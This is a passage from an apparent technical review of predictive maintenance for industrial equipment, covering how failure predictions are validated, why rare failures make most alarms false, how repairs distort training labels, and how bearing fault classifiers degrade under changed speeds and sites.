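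Another way is to cause the faults. In *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main*, researchers deliberately made seven leaks in a water pipeline and ran several statistical methods on the flow and pressure readings. One method detected six of the seven, but it raised so many alarms that the same number placed at random would have done about as well. In the first round of tests, it detected 75% of the leaks from the flow signal, against an expected 70% for random alarms. Another method, which raised few alarms on the flow signal, caught only two leaks. A plant that knew only about the leaks its staff had found could not make this comparison.

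Some studies test their models against patterns in sensor data instead of real faults. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* reports near-perfect accuracy on a large petrochemical pump, but it assigns its labels (normal, early warning and critical) by applying limits to the same sensor readings that the models receive. The models learned to reproduce those limits, so the result doesn't show that they can predict a failure. *HydroPrior*, which covers bearing vibration in hydropower plants, scores its warnings against rapid changes in the signal and says that checking them against real faults will require maintenance logs.

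O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, went further than most in reporting when their system lacked the data to judge a machine. The system, built at IBM, uses a large language model to combine work orders, meter readings and engineers' lists of known failure types, then labels each machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". When they ran it on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites, it labelled a "substantial portion" as "Not Enough Data". That label is much safer than a false "Normal", but a plant would need to know how large the portion was, because it would still have to inspect those machines in the usual way.

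O'Donncha and colleagues measured how often the system's labels agreed with a set of fixed rules. Agreement rose from about 70% to about 90% when they wrote the rules into the model's instructions. They also had other language models check whether the system's statements matched the evidence. Neither test checked which machines later failed.

Repairs also make predictions hard to check. If a team replaces a worn bearing after a warning, the failure never happens, and the warning may look like a false alarm unless someone examines the old bearing. Poland and colleagues don't treat planned maintenance as a fault, so their reported precision could be too low, because some "false" alarms may have pointed to wear that a planned repair removed. Their reported recall could be too high, because a fault that nobody logged counts as healthy running, and missing it doesn't lower the recall.

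### Claims of reduced downtime

Vendors and trade magazines often give a single figure for the benefit of predictive maintenance. Processing Magazine's *How predictive maintenance reduces unplanned downtime in processing plants* (2026) puts it at up to 30% less unplanned downtime. Thomas, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites reductions of 35–45% from better maintenance in general, but adds that these numbers, which manufacturers reported themselves, "do not tell the whole story". *Nonlinear Regression Based Predictive* gives a 50% reduction at a Peruvian fishmeal plant, but this is an estimate from a computer simulation.

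The survey by Thomas and Weiss allows a rough check on how much of the benefit comes from prediction. Unplanned downtime averaged 10.4% of planned production time at plants that relied most on reactive repair, 5.3% at those that favoured scheduled maintenance and 4.3% at those that favoured prediction. Most of the difference is therefore between plants that waited for breakdowns and plants that tried to prevent them. Prediction accounts for about one further percentage point, and the ranges of estimates for the last two groups overlap almost completely. The survey left out chemical and petroleum companies, where a failure can be most dangerous.

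The largest deployment with published results is at Ford's car factory in Almussafes, Spain. *Miniterm, a Novel Virtual Sensor for Predictive Maintenance* (Garcia, Montés et al., 2022) describes the system, which needs no new sensors. The line's existing control computers measure how long each part takes to do its job, such as a clamp closing. If the time moves far outside its initial range, the system emails maintenance staff. By June 2022, it was timing 18,893 components, about 15,000 of them pneumatic cylinders. The alarm uses a simple statistical rule, which replaced two more elaborate algorithms that had missed slow deterioration.

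Between 2016 and 2021, emergency work orders at the factory fell by about 3,000 a year, and the average repair became two hours shorter. There was no comparison with a similar factory or line without the timers. The period began two years before the first timers and ended with two pandemic years, when the fall in European car production could itself have reduced breakdowns. Ford kept the underlying values confidential, so readers can't tell whether 3,000 orders is a small or a large share. Garcia and colleagues also say that detection has reached a limit of 99%, but this figure comes from an older statement that 99% of failures give some advance sign. They don't publish how many alarms were right or how many failures the system missed.

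*Enterprise Integration and Interoperability for Big Data-Driven Processes* describes a similar comparison at one milling station. In the first year, the company replaced the rolls every eight hours, as the supplier specified. In the second, it used predictions to decide when to replace them. It also began slowing the mill and adding more lubricant when it needed to keep running, so any improvement may be due as much to those measures as to the predictions.

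Poland and colleagues saw output efficiency rise from 78.4% to 90.2% over the two years they studied. They don't attribute the rise to the model, because they had no comparison factories without it and because schedules, working practices and production processes changed in the same period.

None of these deployments had a control group. An organisation with nine similar factories could create one by introducing the forecasts in a few factories at a time, in random order, and comparing their downtime with that of the factories still waiting. It could also compare injuries, leaks and emergency stops, but these would probably be too rare to show a difference within two years.

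### The case against prediction in chemical plants

Gysegom, Houthuys and Thibert (2019), consultants at McKinsey, argue in *Predictive maintenance: the wrong solution to the right problem in chemicals* that the method seldom pays in that industry. They give four reasons:

- Most unplanned downtime comes from a few large events, so a model has too few examples to learn from.
- A warning of two days or two weeks is often too short, because shutdowns last several days and teams need months to plan the work and find spare parts.
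- Critical equipment usually has a backup, so the failure of one pump costs little production.
- Planned shutdowns cost plants 5–10% of their potential output, about twice as much as unplanned stoppages.

These are a consultancy's own estimates, and the same article promotes other services based on plant data. But some field evidence supports the first reason. The machines that Poland and colleagues studied had a fault roughly every three months, and Hermansa and colleagues could not find enough failures at a power plant and a steelworks to train a classifier. Newer models don't solve this, because the plant still has too few failures to learn from. Anomaly detectors can be trained without examples of failures, but a plant still needs failures to test them.

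The second reason is that a warning's usefulness depends on what the plant does with it. Gysegom and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a few critical pumps that kept failing and had no backups. New sensors gave the staff only a few hours' notice, but this let them prepare, and the average repair time fell from 6.5 hours to about 3. The plant saved about $120,000 per failure. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, which studies pumps at a petrochemical company in Qatar, aims for warnings only minutes ahead.

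All four reasons concern production, and the balance is different for safety. A backup pump doesn't protect a worker standing beside the first pump when its seal bursts, but even a few hours' warning could. However, the shortage of failures matters even more for safety than for production, because one or two such bursts at a plant are too few to show how often a warning would come in time.

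## What does the rarity of failures do to training, alarms and proof of accuracy?

Dangerous failures are rare, and maintenance makes them rarer, so a model has few examples to learn from. Repairs also distort the records of those examples. Most of the model's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only a few percent of healthy machines. A plant that has one dangerous failure a year would need about 300 years of perfect detection to show that the model misses fewer than 1% of them.

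### Records that end before the failure

A record is "censored" if it ends before the machine fails, usually because the plant replaced the part or the machine is still running. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few run-to-failure records.

Suppose a plant has records of four identical pumps. Two failed, after 300 and 500 days. The plant replaced the other two after 700 and 800 days, while they still worked, so their records are censored, meaning they end before a failure. An engineer who discards the censored records gets an average life of 400 days, which is too low because it leaves out the two longest-lived pumps. Counting the replacements as failures gives 575 days, which is still too low because those two pumps would have lasted longer than 700 and 800 days.

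Survival analysis, which statisticians developed largely for medical studies, uses both kinds of record. It treats a censored record as evidence that the pump lasted at least until the record ended. The simplest version assumes a constant failure rate and divides the two failures by the four pumps' combined 2,300 days of running, which gives one failure per 1,150 days. More realistic versions let the rate change with age and sensor readings.

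These methods usually assume that a replaced pump was no more likely to fail soon than a similar pump that stayed in service. Predictive maintenance breaks this assumption by replacing the pumps that look worst. Unless the model has the readings that prompted each replacement, it will tend to overestimate how long pumps last.

Maintenance can also make records that do end in failure misleading, as the review *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) points out. Suppose a crew greases a bearing on day 200 and it fails on day 600. The record shows 410 days of remaining life on day 190, although the bearing might have lasted only another 50 days without the grease. A model trained on this record learns to associate a dry bearing's readings with a long remaining life.

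### How repairs mislead the next model

A repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed the warning, so somebody has to decide how to label the case before the model is next trained.

One option is to count any alarm on a preventively replaced machine as false. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) scores its models this way. If a plant retrains its model on such labels, the model learns that real warning signs, such as a bearing's vibration, are harmless. The next time a bearing vibrates that way, the retrained model may not raise an alarm, so nobody repairs the bearing and it fails.

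*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same loop in medicine, where models predict which patients will return to hospital. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, retraining it on those good outcomes can make it underestimate the risk for later patients, who may then not get the treatment.

The other obvious option is to label every predicted failure as a real one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, measured the effect on models that predict failures of Microsoft's cloud servers. When a model flags a server, Microsoft moves the work to another machine or restarts the server, so nobody can tell whether it would have failed. False alarms then enter the training data as failures. After three weekly rounds of retraining, the average F1 of four types of neural network had fallen from 78% to 57%.

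Some of that fall had causes other than bad labels. In a separate five-week test, Microsoft used an experimental set-up that revealed the true outcomes and retrained the models on them, but F1 still fell from 78% to 72%. If the two tests are comparable, bad labels account for roughly 15 of the 21 points.

Leaving out the doubtful cases doesn't solve the problem. The table shows the average F1 after retraining for three ways of handling them, on Microsoft's servers and on disks from two other cloud companies.

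| Treatment of predicted failures in retraining | Microsoft servers | Backblaze disks | Alibaba disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the true outcome (normally unknown) | 72.5% | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| Leave them out | 62.2% | 58.9% | 36.6% |
| Count each as part failure, part healthy | 69.3% | 70.2% | 45.3% |

Leaving them out works badly because the remaining failures are the ones the previous model missed. On the Backblaze data, these were only about 19% of the cases that should have been labeled as failures. By the last round, recall had dropped to 44%, compared with 71% for models retrained on the true outcomes.

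The third method, which Li and colleagues propose, uses the model's precision from its first validation test. If 80% of the alarms in that test were right, each later unverified alarm counts as 80% of a failure and 20% of a healthy case. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it depends on an initial period in which the team knew the true outcomes. If precision later changes, the weights will be wrong.

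These are servers and disks, and a plant can't leave a pump full of hot solvent running to see whether a warning was right. But a technician can open the removed bearing and record whether it was damaged, which gives a reliable label for a fault classifier. The inspection doesn't provide a label for remaining useful life because it won't show when the bearing would have failed.

### Getting more from few failures

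In tests on real and simulated machines, the best regression model predicted remaining useful life more accurately than any survival model, although survival models seem well suited to plants because they can also learn from machines that have not yet failed. *Unified Evaluation of Predictive Models for Failure Prediction* (Giannoulidis, Iordanis and Tzompanaki, 2026) compared four survival models with eleven regression models, which could train only on machines that had failed. On real Scania trucks, the best regression model had a median error of 19% of the true remaining life, compared with 39% or more for the survival models. On 100 simulated machines, the best regression model had an error of 0.6%, compared with 5% for the best survival model.

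A survival model outputs a curve showing a machine's chance of lasting different lengths of time, such as 95% for 30 more days and 60% for 90. Giannoulidis and colleagues found that these curves fell too gradually for machines about to fail. For one simulated machine, a survival model put the chance of survival at around 77% at the times when the machine failed. Accurate probabilities would have been spread evenly between 0 and 100% at those times. Anyone using this curve to decide whether the machine was safe to run would have been badly misled.

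However, the test favored the regressors. The data had only one censored sample for every two complete ones, and all the test machines eventually failed, because the error in a remaining-life prediction can't be calculated without a failure date. In a plant where nearly every record is censored, a regressor would have almost nothing to learn from, and a survival model might well do better.

If only 5 of 1,000 training examples are faulty, a classifier can get 99.5% of them right by calling everything healthy. Engineers can use class weighting to count each faulty example 199 times as much as a healthy one, which gives both classes equal total weight. This stops the classifier from ignoring faults, but it still has only five faulty examples to learn from.

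In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) tested how many faulty examples are enough to train a detector. They generated healthy data in three clusters and faulty data spread over the surface of a sphere, then trained 14 detectors on sets of different sizes. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors on examples described by ten numbers. Each range covers 95% of the simulations, and an ideal detector would score 0.99.

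| Detector | 5 faults in 1,000 examples | 50 faults in 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest healthy examples | 0.95–0.98 | 0.97 |
| Class-weighted classifier (support vector machine) | 0.36–0.92 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Combination of anomaly scores and fault labels (XGBOD) | 0.87–0.96 | 0.97–0.98 |

With fewer than about 20 faults, detectors trained only on healthy data did best. Detectors trained with fault labels caught up at around 30 to 50 faults, and adding more healthy examples made little difference to any of them. Much of the gain from labels, which Wheat and colleagues describe as large, reflects how poorly the label-based detectors did when there were few faults. At 50 faults, they led the simple distance method by about 0.01.

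The simulation also favors detectors that use labels, because its training and test faults come from the same distribution. A plant's sixth fault may look nothing like the first five, so I expect a plant to need more than 50 examples, spread over the kinds of fault it must detect. The experiment didn't include an unweighted version of the same classifier, so it doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

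Engineers can also create examples of faults by damaging parts on purpose or by simulating the faults. Wheat and colleagues point out that some defects are hard to reproduce, and that artificial data can't fully replace real data if the two have different distributions. Engineers must know which fault to imitate, so neither method can supply examples of a failure nobody has thought of.

Some methods described as working with scarce data deal with missing readings, not a shortage of failures. Cheng, Pang and Hu (2025), in *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data*, randomly deleted 50% to 90% of the training readings from the simulated C-MAPSS engines. Their model estimates the remaining life separately from each reading, then fits one declining curve through each engine's estimates. With 90% of the readings deleted, its RMSE was between 16 and 20 flights on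 the four C-MAPSS datasets, compared with 34 to 37 for an LSTM that filled the gaps by interpolation.

When they deleted 90% of the test readings as well, the error on FD002 rose to 26 flights. Every training engine still ran to failure, so the model had 100 or more complete lives to learn from. The result is useful for a plant that takes a vibration reading once a month, but not for one that has never let a pump fail. Yan and colleagues tested a method on records without failures, which is closer to what the second plant needs, though they too used only simulations.

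### Why most alarms are false

Even a well-trained model can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a plant has 1,000 bearings, of which 10 are faulty, and its detector has 90% recall and a 24% false-alarm rate, like the best inner-race detector on unseen Paderborn bearings. It flags 9 of the 10 faulty bearings and 24% of the 990 healthy ones, or about 238. Only 9 of the 247 alarms are real, a precision of 3.6%.

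In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are faulty and flagged, and the bottom adds the share that are healthy but flagged. When faults are already rare and become rarer, true alarms fall in proportion to b, while false alarms hardly change because 1 − b is already close to 1.

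At a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, about the same as the best Ottawa inner-race detector's, the same plant gets 9 true alarms and about 64 false ones, so its precision is 12%. The table shows precision at 90% recall for three base rates.

| Faulty bearings per 1,000 | False-alarm rate 24% | False-alarm rate 6.5% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 61% | 91% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 12% | 48% |
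| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 8% |

If 10 bearings in 1,000 are faulty, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Improving recall can't achieve this, because at a false-alarm rate of 24%, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.6% to 4%.

A precision figure from a test therefore applies only to fleets with a similar base rate. The detector with the 24% false-alarm rate has a precision of 79% if researchers test it on data in which half the cases are faulty. Poland and colleagues avoided this mistake by balancing only the training data, but the base rate in their test was still high, at 27.3%. If their reported recall and precision are accurate, the false-alarm rate was about 7%. With faults ten times rarer, the same model would have a precision of about 25% instead of 82%.

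A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example, checking the 247 flagged bearings finds 9 of the 10 faults, while checking all 1,000 finds every one. Those 247 checks are worthwhile if each takes five minutes with a handheld vibration meter, but not if each means stopping the machine and taking it apart. Wheat and colleagues describe a common practice in quality control, in which an automatic test screens everything and a more accurate inspection follows. If the second check has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it leaves about 20 alarms, of which about 8 are real faults, but total recall drops from 90% to 81%.

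The absence of an alarm can also be misleading. Only one of the 753 bearings that the first detector passes is faulty, so "healthy" is correct 99.9% of the time. But it would be correct 99% of the time even if the detector never raised an alarm, so operators can learn little about how many faults it misses from a long run of machines that raised no alarm and turned out fine.

### How many failures it takes to show a low miss rate

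If a model has flagged all n failures so far, and the failures are independent, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n. A model with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of missing none of them, and the limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%. This is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 failures, the limit is about 1%.

| Failures, all detected | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
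|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1% |

The table uses the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is too high for very small n. A single miss raises the number of failures needed for a 1% limit from about 300 to about 475.

Real data sets fall far short of this. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso et al., 2022) describes recordings from the air compressor of a train in service, with two air leaks and one oil leak that the company classed as catastrophic failures. A model that caught all three could still miss more than half of such failures. Even the synthetic test set in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), with 2,000 machines, has only 66 failures, so catching them all would show only that the model probably misses no more than 4.4% of failures. The test also leaves out failures that occur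 at random, whatever the sensors show, so this limit would apply only to predictable failures.

A large fleet can collect enough cases of ordinary faults. The 72 machines that Poland and colleagues studied each had a fault about every three months, or nearly 300 a year in total. A plant that has one dangerous failure a year would need 300 years to collect 300 cases. A company with 50 similar plants would need six years, but only if it kept the same model throughout, because each retrained model needs its own evidence.

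Acting on the warnings makes failures even harder to count. If the plant repairs every machine the model flags, the only failures that happen are the ones the model missed. The plant can confirm correct warnings only by inspecting the parts it removed, and without records of those inspections it can't estimate the miss rate.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the rate of missed failures, because healthy machines supply thousands of cases within weeks. This gives managers an incentive to raise the alarm threshold, since false alarms drop visibly within a month but the extra missed failures could take decades to notice.

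Small samples also make it hard to choose a model. With five faulty examples, Wheat and colleagues could put only one in each of their five validation tests. When they picked the detector with the best validation AUROC, its score on new data was sometimes 13 points lower than expected if each example had ten measurements, and 48 points lower if each had two. Estimates of the miss rate were less reliable than estimates of AUROC, and the researchers advise caution about any miss rate calculated from validation data.

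### Testing a prediction without waiting for a failure

Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar (2026), in *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms*, propose a way to check estimates of remaining useful life on machines that never fail. They work at the oilfield-services company SLB, whose customers replace equipment before it breaks. They treat the machine's present condition as if it were the failure point and check whether earlier predictions correctly timed when the machine would reach it.

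Take a filter that slowly clogs, so that the pressure drop across it rises. Today is day 240 and the pressure drop is 2.0 psi, well below the replacement limit. The check works as follows:

1. Take an old forecast, for example from day 140, and find when it expected the pressure drop to reach 2.0 psi. Suppose the answer was 130 days ahead.
2. Compare that with the time it really took, which was 100 days. With a tolerance of 40%, anything from 60 to 140 days passes, so this forecast is acceptable.
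3. Repeat for other past forecasts. As in the α–λ test, the permitted error is smaller for more recent forecasts.
4. Average the passes and fails, usually giving recent forecasts more weight. The result is "good" if the weighted share of passes is at least half.
5. Repeat the whole check on later dates and track how often the result is good.

A simpler check is whether the old forecast of today's sensor reading was within, say, 20% of the actual reading. Roychoudhury and colleagues tried both checks on four systems, with 200 to 350 days of data each. The middle columns show the weighted share of acceptable forecasts on one example date per system. The last column shows the average share of "good" results for the sensor forecasts over the final 30% of the period, with all results weighted equally.

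| System and wear signal | Sensor forecasts within 20% | Time estimates within 40% | Sensor forecasts, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-plant filter, pressure drop | 0.62 (good) | 0.14 (bad) | 0.95 |
| High-voltage bushing, conductance | 1.00 (good) | 0.14 (bad) | 1.00 |
| Hot-oil heater, heat output | 0.36 (bad) | 0.00 (bad) | 0.76 |
| Gas-separation membrane, CO₂ flow | 1.00 (good) | 0.40 (bad) | 0.99 |

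The excellent averages describe only the sensor forecasts. On the example dates, the estimates of remaining useful life (RUL) failed on all four systems, even with a tolerance of 40%. Early estimates for the filter and the heater were too long, which is dangerous because the equipment could fail sooner than predicted. The RUL estimates may have been better on other dates, but a customer who saw only the last column would get a much too favourable impression of them.

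The two checks can disagree this much because wear is slow. If the pressure drop rose from 1.6 to 2.0 psi over 100 days, a forecast that it would stay at 1.6 psi would never be more than 20% too low, so it would pass the sensor check. But that forecast never reaches 2.0 psi, so it is useless for estimating remaining life. Roychoudhury and colleagues leave a comparison with a simple baseline for future work, and a forecast of no change would be a good first baseline.

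The method assumes that the wear signal moves mostly in one direction, at a rate that doesn't change abruptly, that the sensor is reliable, and that the model issues forecasts often enough to check. If a crew cleans the filter halfway through, engineers have to evaluate the periods before and after separately. Roychoudhury and colleagues call good results necessary but not sufficient, because wear can speed up near the end of a machine's life. A model that predicted the first 0.4 psi correctly might still greatly overestimate the time left near the end.

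The method does not work for sudden failures. If a relief valve sticks or a shaft snaps with no earlier trend in the readings, there is no intermediate condition to check a forecast against, so the plant still has to count how many of these failures the model caught and how many it missed.

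## What happens when operating conditions change, and can the model tell?

When a plant slows a pump down, switches to a thicker feedstock, fits a new sensor or opens a second site, the data the model receives no longer matches the data it was trained on. This mismatch is called distribution shift. In one test on bearings, changing the shaft speed left a fault classifier barely better than guessing, while changing the load hardly affected it. Software can often detect that the readings have changed, but it usually can't detect that the same readings now indicate a different machine condition unless somebody checks the machine.

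### Changed readings and changed meanings

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) separates two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of readings changes, but a given set of readings still implies the same remaining life. In a conditional shift, the same readings imply a different remaining life. Many changes in a plant cause both.

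| Change | Example | Do the readings change? | Does their meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speed, load or feedstock | A pump slows from 1,500 to 900 rpm | Yes | Only if the model doesn't receive the speed as an input |
| Repaired or replaced part | A new impeller moves more water for the same motor current | Yes | Yes, because the old normal flow now suggests a blockage |
| Drifting or moved sensor | A thermometer starts to read 4 °C low | Slightly | Yes, because 80 °C on the screen now means 84 °C |
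| New fault type | A seal wears out in a pump whose records contain only bearing failures | Perhaps not at first | Yes, because the same readings can precede a much earlier failure |
| Different site | The same pump model stands on a weaker foundation and moves a dirtier liquid | Yes | Usually |

The first row shows that the kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If the model receives the shaft speed, a slower pump just produces an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Without the speed, the same vibration level can mean different things at different speeds, and the model can't learn to tell them apart from vibration alone.

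Known operating conditions are the easiest case, because engineers can scale the readings within each condition, as Gupta did on C-MAPSS. However, in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, Adeel (2026) found that this scaling reduced XGBoost's RMSE on FD002 but slightly worsened its NASA score, from 12,616 to 13,289. The NASA score penalises late estimates more than early ones. Scaling also needs data from each condition, and a plant has none for a condition it has just started to use.

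Fixed maintenance schedules also become less reliable when operating conditions change. Salinas-Camus and colleagues point out that designers usually set the intervals before a machine enters service, and that these intervals may no longer suit the machine if the plant runs it differently.

### Training at one speed and testing at another

Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, trained classifiers on Paderborn bearings turning at 1,500 rpm, then tested them on different bearings, changing one condition at a time. The classifiers had to choose among a healthy bearing, an outer-race fault and an inner-race fault, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

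The table compares a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the signal, with a Fourier neural operator, which works on the signal's frequencies. It shows their accuracy after training in the old condition and after training on labelled recordings from the new one.

| New condition | Neural operator, trained in old condition | Neural operator, trained in new condition | Convolutional network, trained in old condition | Convolutional network, trained in new condition |
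|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cut to 900 rpm | 36% | 97% | 38% | 65% |
| Lower torque | 95% | 95% | 81% | 81% |
| Lower radial force | 93% | 97% | 78% | 78% |

The drop at 900 rpm occurred because a damaged bearing knocks less often when the shaft turns more slowly. A pit on the outer race of this bearing produces about 3.05 knocks per turn of the shaft, which is 76 knocks a second at 1,500 rpm and 46 at 900 rpm. The neural operator had learned to detect faults from a peak near 76 and to disregard the region around 46. It therefore classified nearly every bearing as healthy, and its recall was 3% for outer-race faults and 4% for inner-race faults. In a plant, operators would get almost no alarms from the model.

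Engineers have long dealt with changes in shaft speed by order tracking, which samples the vibration per degree of shaft rotation instead of per second. The outer-race peak then stays at 3.05 per turn at any speed. With this input, the neural operator's accuracy at 900 rpm rose from 36% to 61%, but its mistakes shifted towards false alarms. It recognised 74% of outer-race and 84% of inner-race faults, but called 76% of healthy windows faulty. Order tracking also depends on an accurate speed measurement. A 1% error in speed reduced accuracy to 51%, and a 2% error removed the benefit.

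These scores come from nine bearings, three per class, with one from each class held out at a time. Scores on the larger Paderborn collection vary widely with the choice of held-out bearings, so a different nine could give different results. But the gap between 36% and 97% is much larger than that variation, and it has a physical explanation.

The models had more trouble with a new kind of damage than with a new speed. Nagaswetha and Pathak trained them on Case Western bearing faults of two sizes and tested them on the third. No model recognised the 0.014-inch outer-race fault after training on the smaller and larger ones, even with labelled data from the new load. The recordings may be part of the reason, since earlier researchers found several of the 0.014-inch ones difficult or impossible to diagnose by conventional analysis. Still, a plant can't assume that a model trained on two pit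 sizes will recognise one in between.

### Domain adaptation, step by step

Domain adaptation tries to carry a model over to a new condition without collecting labelled faults there. Researchers call the old condition the source and the new one the target. The best-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network, works as follows:

1. Engineers gather labelled windows of data from the source and unlabelled windows from the target.
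2. A neural network called an encoder turns each window into a short list of numbers, its features. Nagaswetha and Pathak used 16.
3. A fault classifier learns to read the fault from the features of the source windows, which have labels.
4. A second classifier, the domain classifier, learns to tell from the features whether a window came from the source or the target.
5. The training procedure adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the domain classifier does worse. In practice, software calculates the adjustment that would help the domain classifier and reverses its sign before applying it to the encoder.
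6. When the domain classifier can do no better than guess, source and target windows have similar features, and engineers apply the fault classifier to the target.

A simpler method replaces steps 4 and 5 with a formula for the distance between the two groups of features, usually the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and trains the encoder to reduce that distance. In *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, a survey of this work on jet engines, Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025) judge that the adversarial method handles complicated differences better. But its training can be unstable, and the encoder may match some features while discarding the signs of wear. Training with a distance formula is more stable and suits moderate shifts.

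For the bearings at 900 rpm, Nagaswetha and Pathak used MMD with unlabelled target data. With order tracking, the neural operator's accuracy rose from 61% to 95%, close to the 97% from training on labelled target data. Without order tracking, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs. None of the four adaptation methods they tried usefully improved the convolutional network with either input. So most of the gain came from an engineer knowing which part of the signal shifts with speed, and adaptation removed the remaining difference.

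When Nagaswetha and Pathak added labels for 3% of the target data, the neural operator with order tracking did nearly as well without feature matching, reaching 92%.

*An LLM-based Two-Stage Transformer Framework for Cross-Domain Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model adapted to a larger change, from one bearing dataset to another, using labels for 10% of the new dataset. Its average score is 92.6%, with 100% on Case Western and about 85–87% on Paderborn. If the labelled windows and the test windows came from the same bearings, as they do in most published tests, these scores would overstate how well the model works on bearings it wasn't trained on.

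### Adapting with healthy data only

The unlabelled data in the 900 rpm test came from both faulty and healthy bearings. A plant that has just changed a pump's speed probably has data only from healthy bearings at the new speed, which undermines the method.

Suppose a third of the source windows are faulty and all the target windows are healthy. The encoder can make the source and target windows look identical only by giving faulty source windows the same features as healthy target windows, which erases the difference between a fault and normal running. The fault classifier counteracts this because it has to separate faulty from healthy source windows, so the outcome depends on which objective has more influence on the encoder. Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, prove that as long as the classifier keeps the source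 faults separate, the domain classifier can always distinguish source from target windows to some degree. In the best case, the healthy windows of both machines overlap and the faulty ones stay apart.

Wang, Li and Shi add a penalty for any alarm on the target's healthy windows. To test this, they trained a model on one type of ball bearing and moved it to another type under a lighter load, on the same rig at the same speed, with eight seconds of healthy data from the second bearing. The table compares the results on the rest of that bearing's record with those of a program that always raises an alarm.

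| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50% | 100% | 66% |
| Domain classifier and MMD | 74% | 92% | 82% |
| Domain classifier, MMD and healthy-data penalty | 71% | almost 100% | 83% |
| Permanent alarm | 100% | 67% | 80% |

Adaptation raised recall by more than 20 points, and the extra penalty removed nearly all false alarms. However, the test used one pair of bearings, the model predicts faults only about two seconds ahead, and it still missed 29% of the faulty windows. Wang, Li and Shi show why they can't guarantee fewer misses. Healthy data from the new machine lets them limit false alarms, but it doesn't show what a fault on that machine looks like.

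They also calculate that the penalty is worth using if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed faulty window. For a pump that moves hot solvent, a miss probably costs far more than twice as much as a false alarm, so the version without the penalty, which has more false alarms but slightly higher recall, would be the better choice.

Noise on the new machine can also make the adapted model less accurate. When Wang, Li and Shi added a steady hum to the target's vibration, like that from a nearby motor, the models without the penalty flagged nearly every window, with a precision of 26–30%. The penalty raised precision to 37–48%, but it depends on clean healthy data. With heavy random noise in that data, the model with the penalty had an F1 of 71% in one setting, against 79% for the ordinary adversarial method.

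Estimates of remaining useful life have a similar problem. The source engines have run from new to failure, while the target machine may be only a few months old, so matching the two groups as a whole mixes worn engines with fresh ones. Wang, Ragab and colleagues describe matching the groups stage by stage, healthy with healthy and worn with worn. Without labels, the software has to estimate each target window's stage using the model it is trying to correct. Another option is fine-tuning, or retraining part of the network on labelled data from the new machine. For remaining useful life, that requires machines that have already failed in the new setting.

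### False alarms from unfamiliar conditions at EDF

Few companies publish what happens to a deployed detector when conditions change. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) does so for TAMIS, a system at the French electricity producer EDF. TAMIS monitors production forecasts, not the health of machines. Each forecast is a list of 48 half-hourly values for the next day, such as a power station's planned output or a reservoir's level. An odd forecast may come from bad data or an irregular plan even when every turbine is working properly. The results are relevant to failure prediction only because TAMIS works in a similar way to failure detectors, by comparing new data with a record of normal behaviour.

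For each forecast, the software computes 20 features, such as the maximum, the largest jump and the number of missing values, and compares them with three years of history. Experts receive a daily report of the most unusual cases. Vautier and colleagues say events outside the training distribution cause most of the false positives, though they give no count.

They also tested how well the system transfers. They trained it on a mixture of thermal and hydraulic data, where its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.84, and applied it to separate thermal data. Its score fell by about 34%, compared with 53% for its better single component. The new thermal data contains only 12 anomalies, so one or two of them could change these figures a lot. The new data may also be harder. A 34% fall implies a score of about 0.55, and Vautier and colleagues report 0.555 for thermal data in their main comparison.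 If the 0.555 comes from a system trained on the thermal data, the unfamiliar conditions barely reduced performance.

When EDF adds a production unit with no labelled history, it starts with the general model. Experts then accept or reject the alerts in the daily report, and EDF retrains the model on their decisions. This is a practical way to collect labels under new operating conditions, but the labels cover only what the model ranked as unusual. If the new unit has a kind of anomaly that the general model ranks low, the experts may never see it, in which case retraining won't correct the mistake.

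### A lower bound on remaining life

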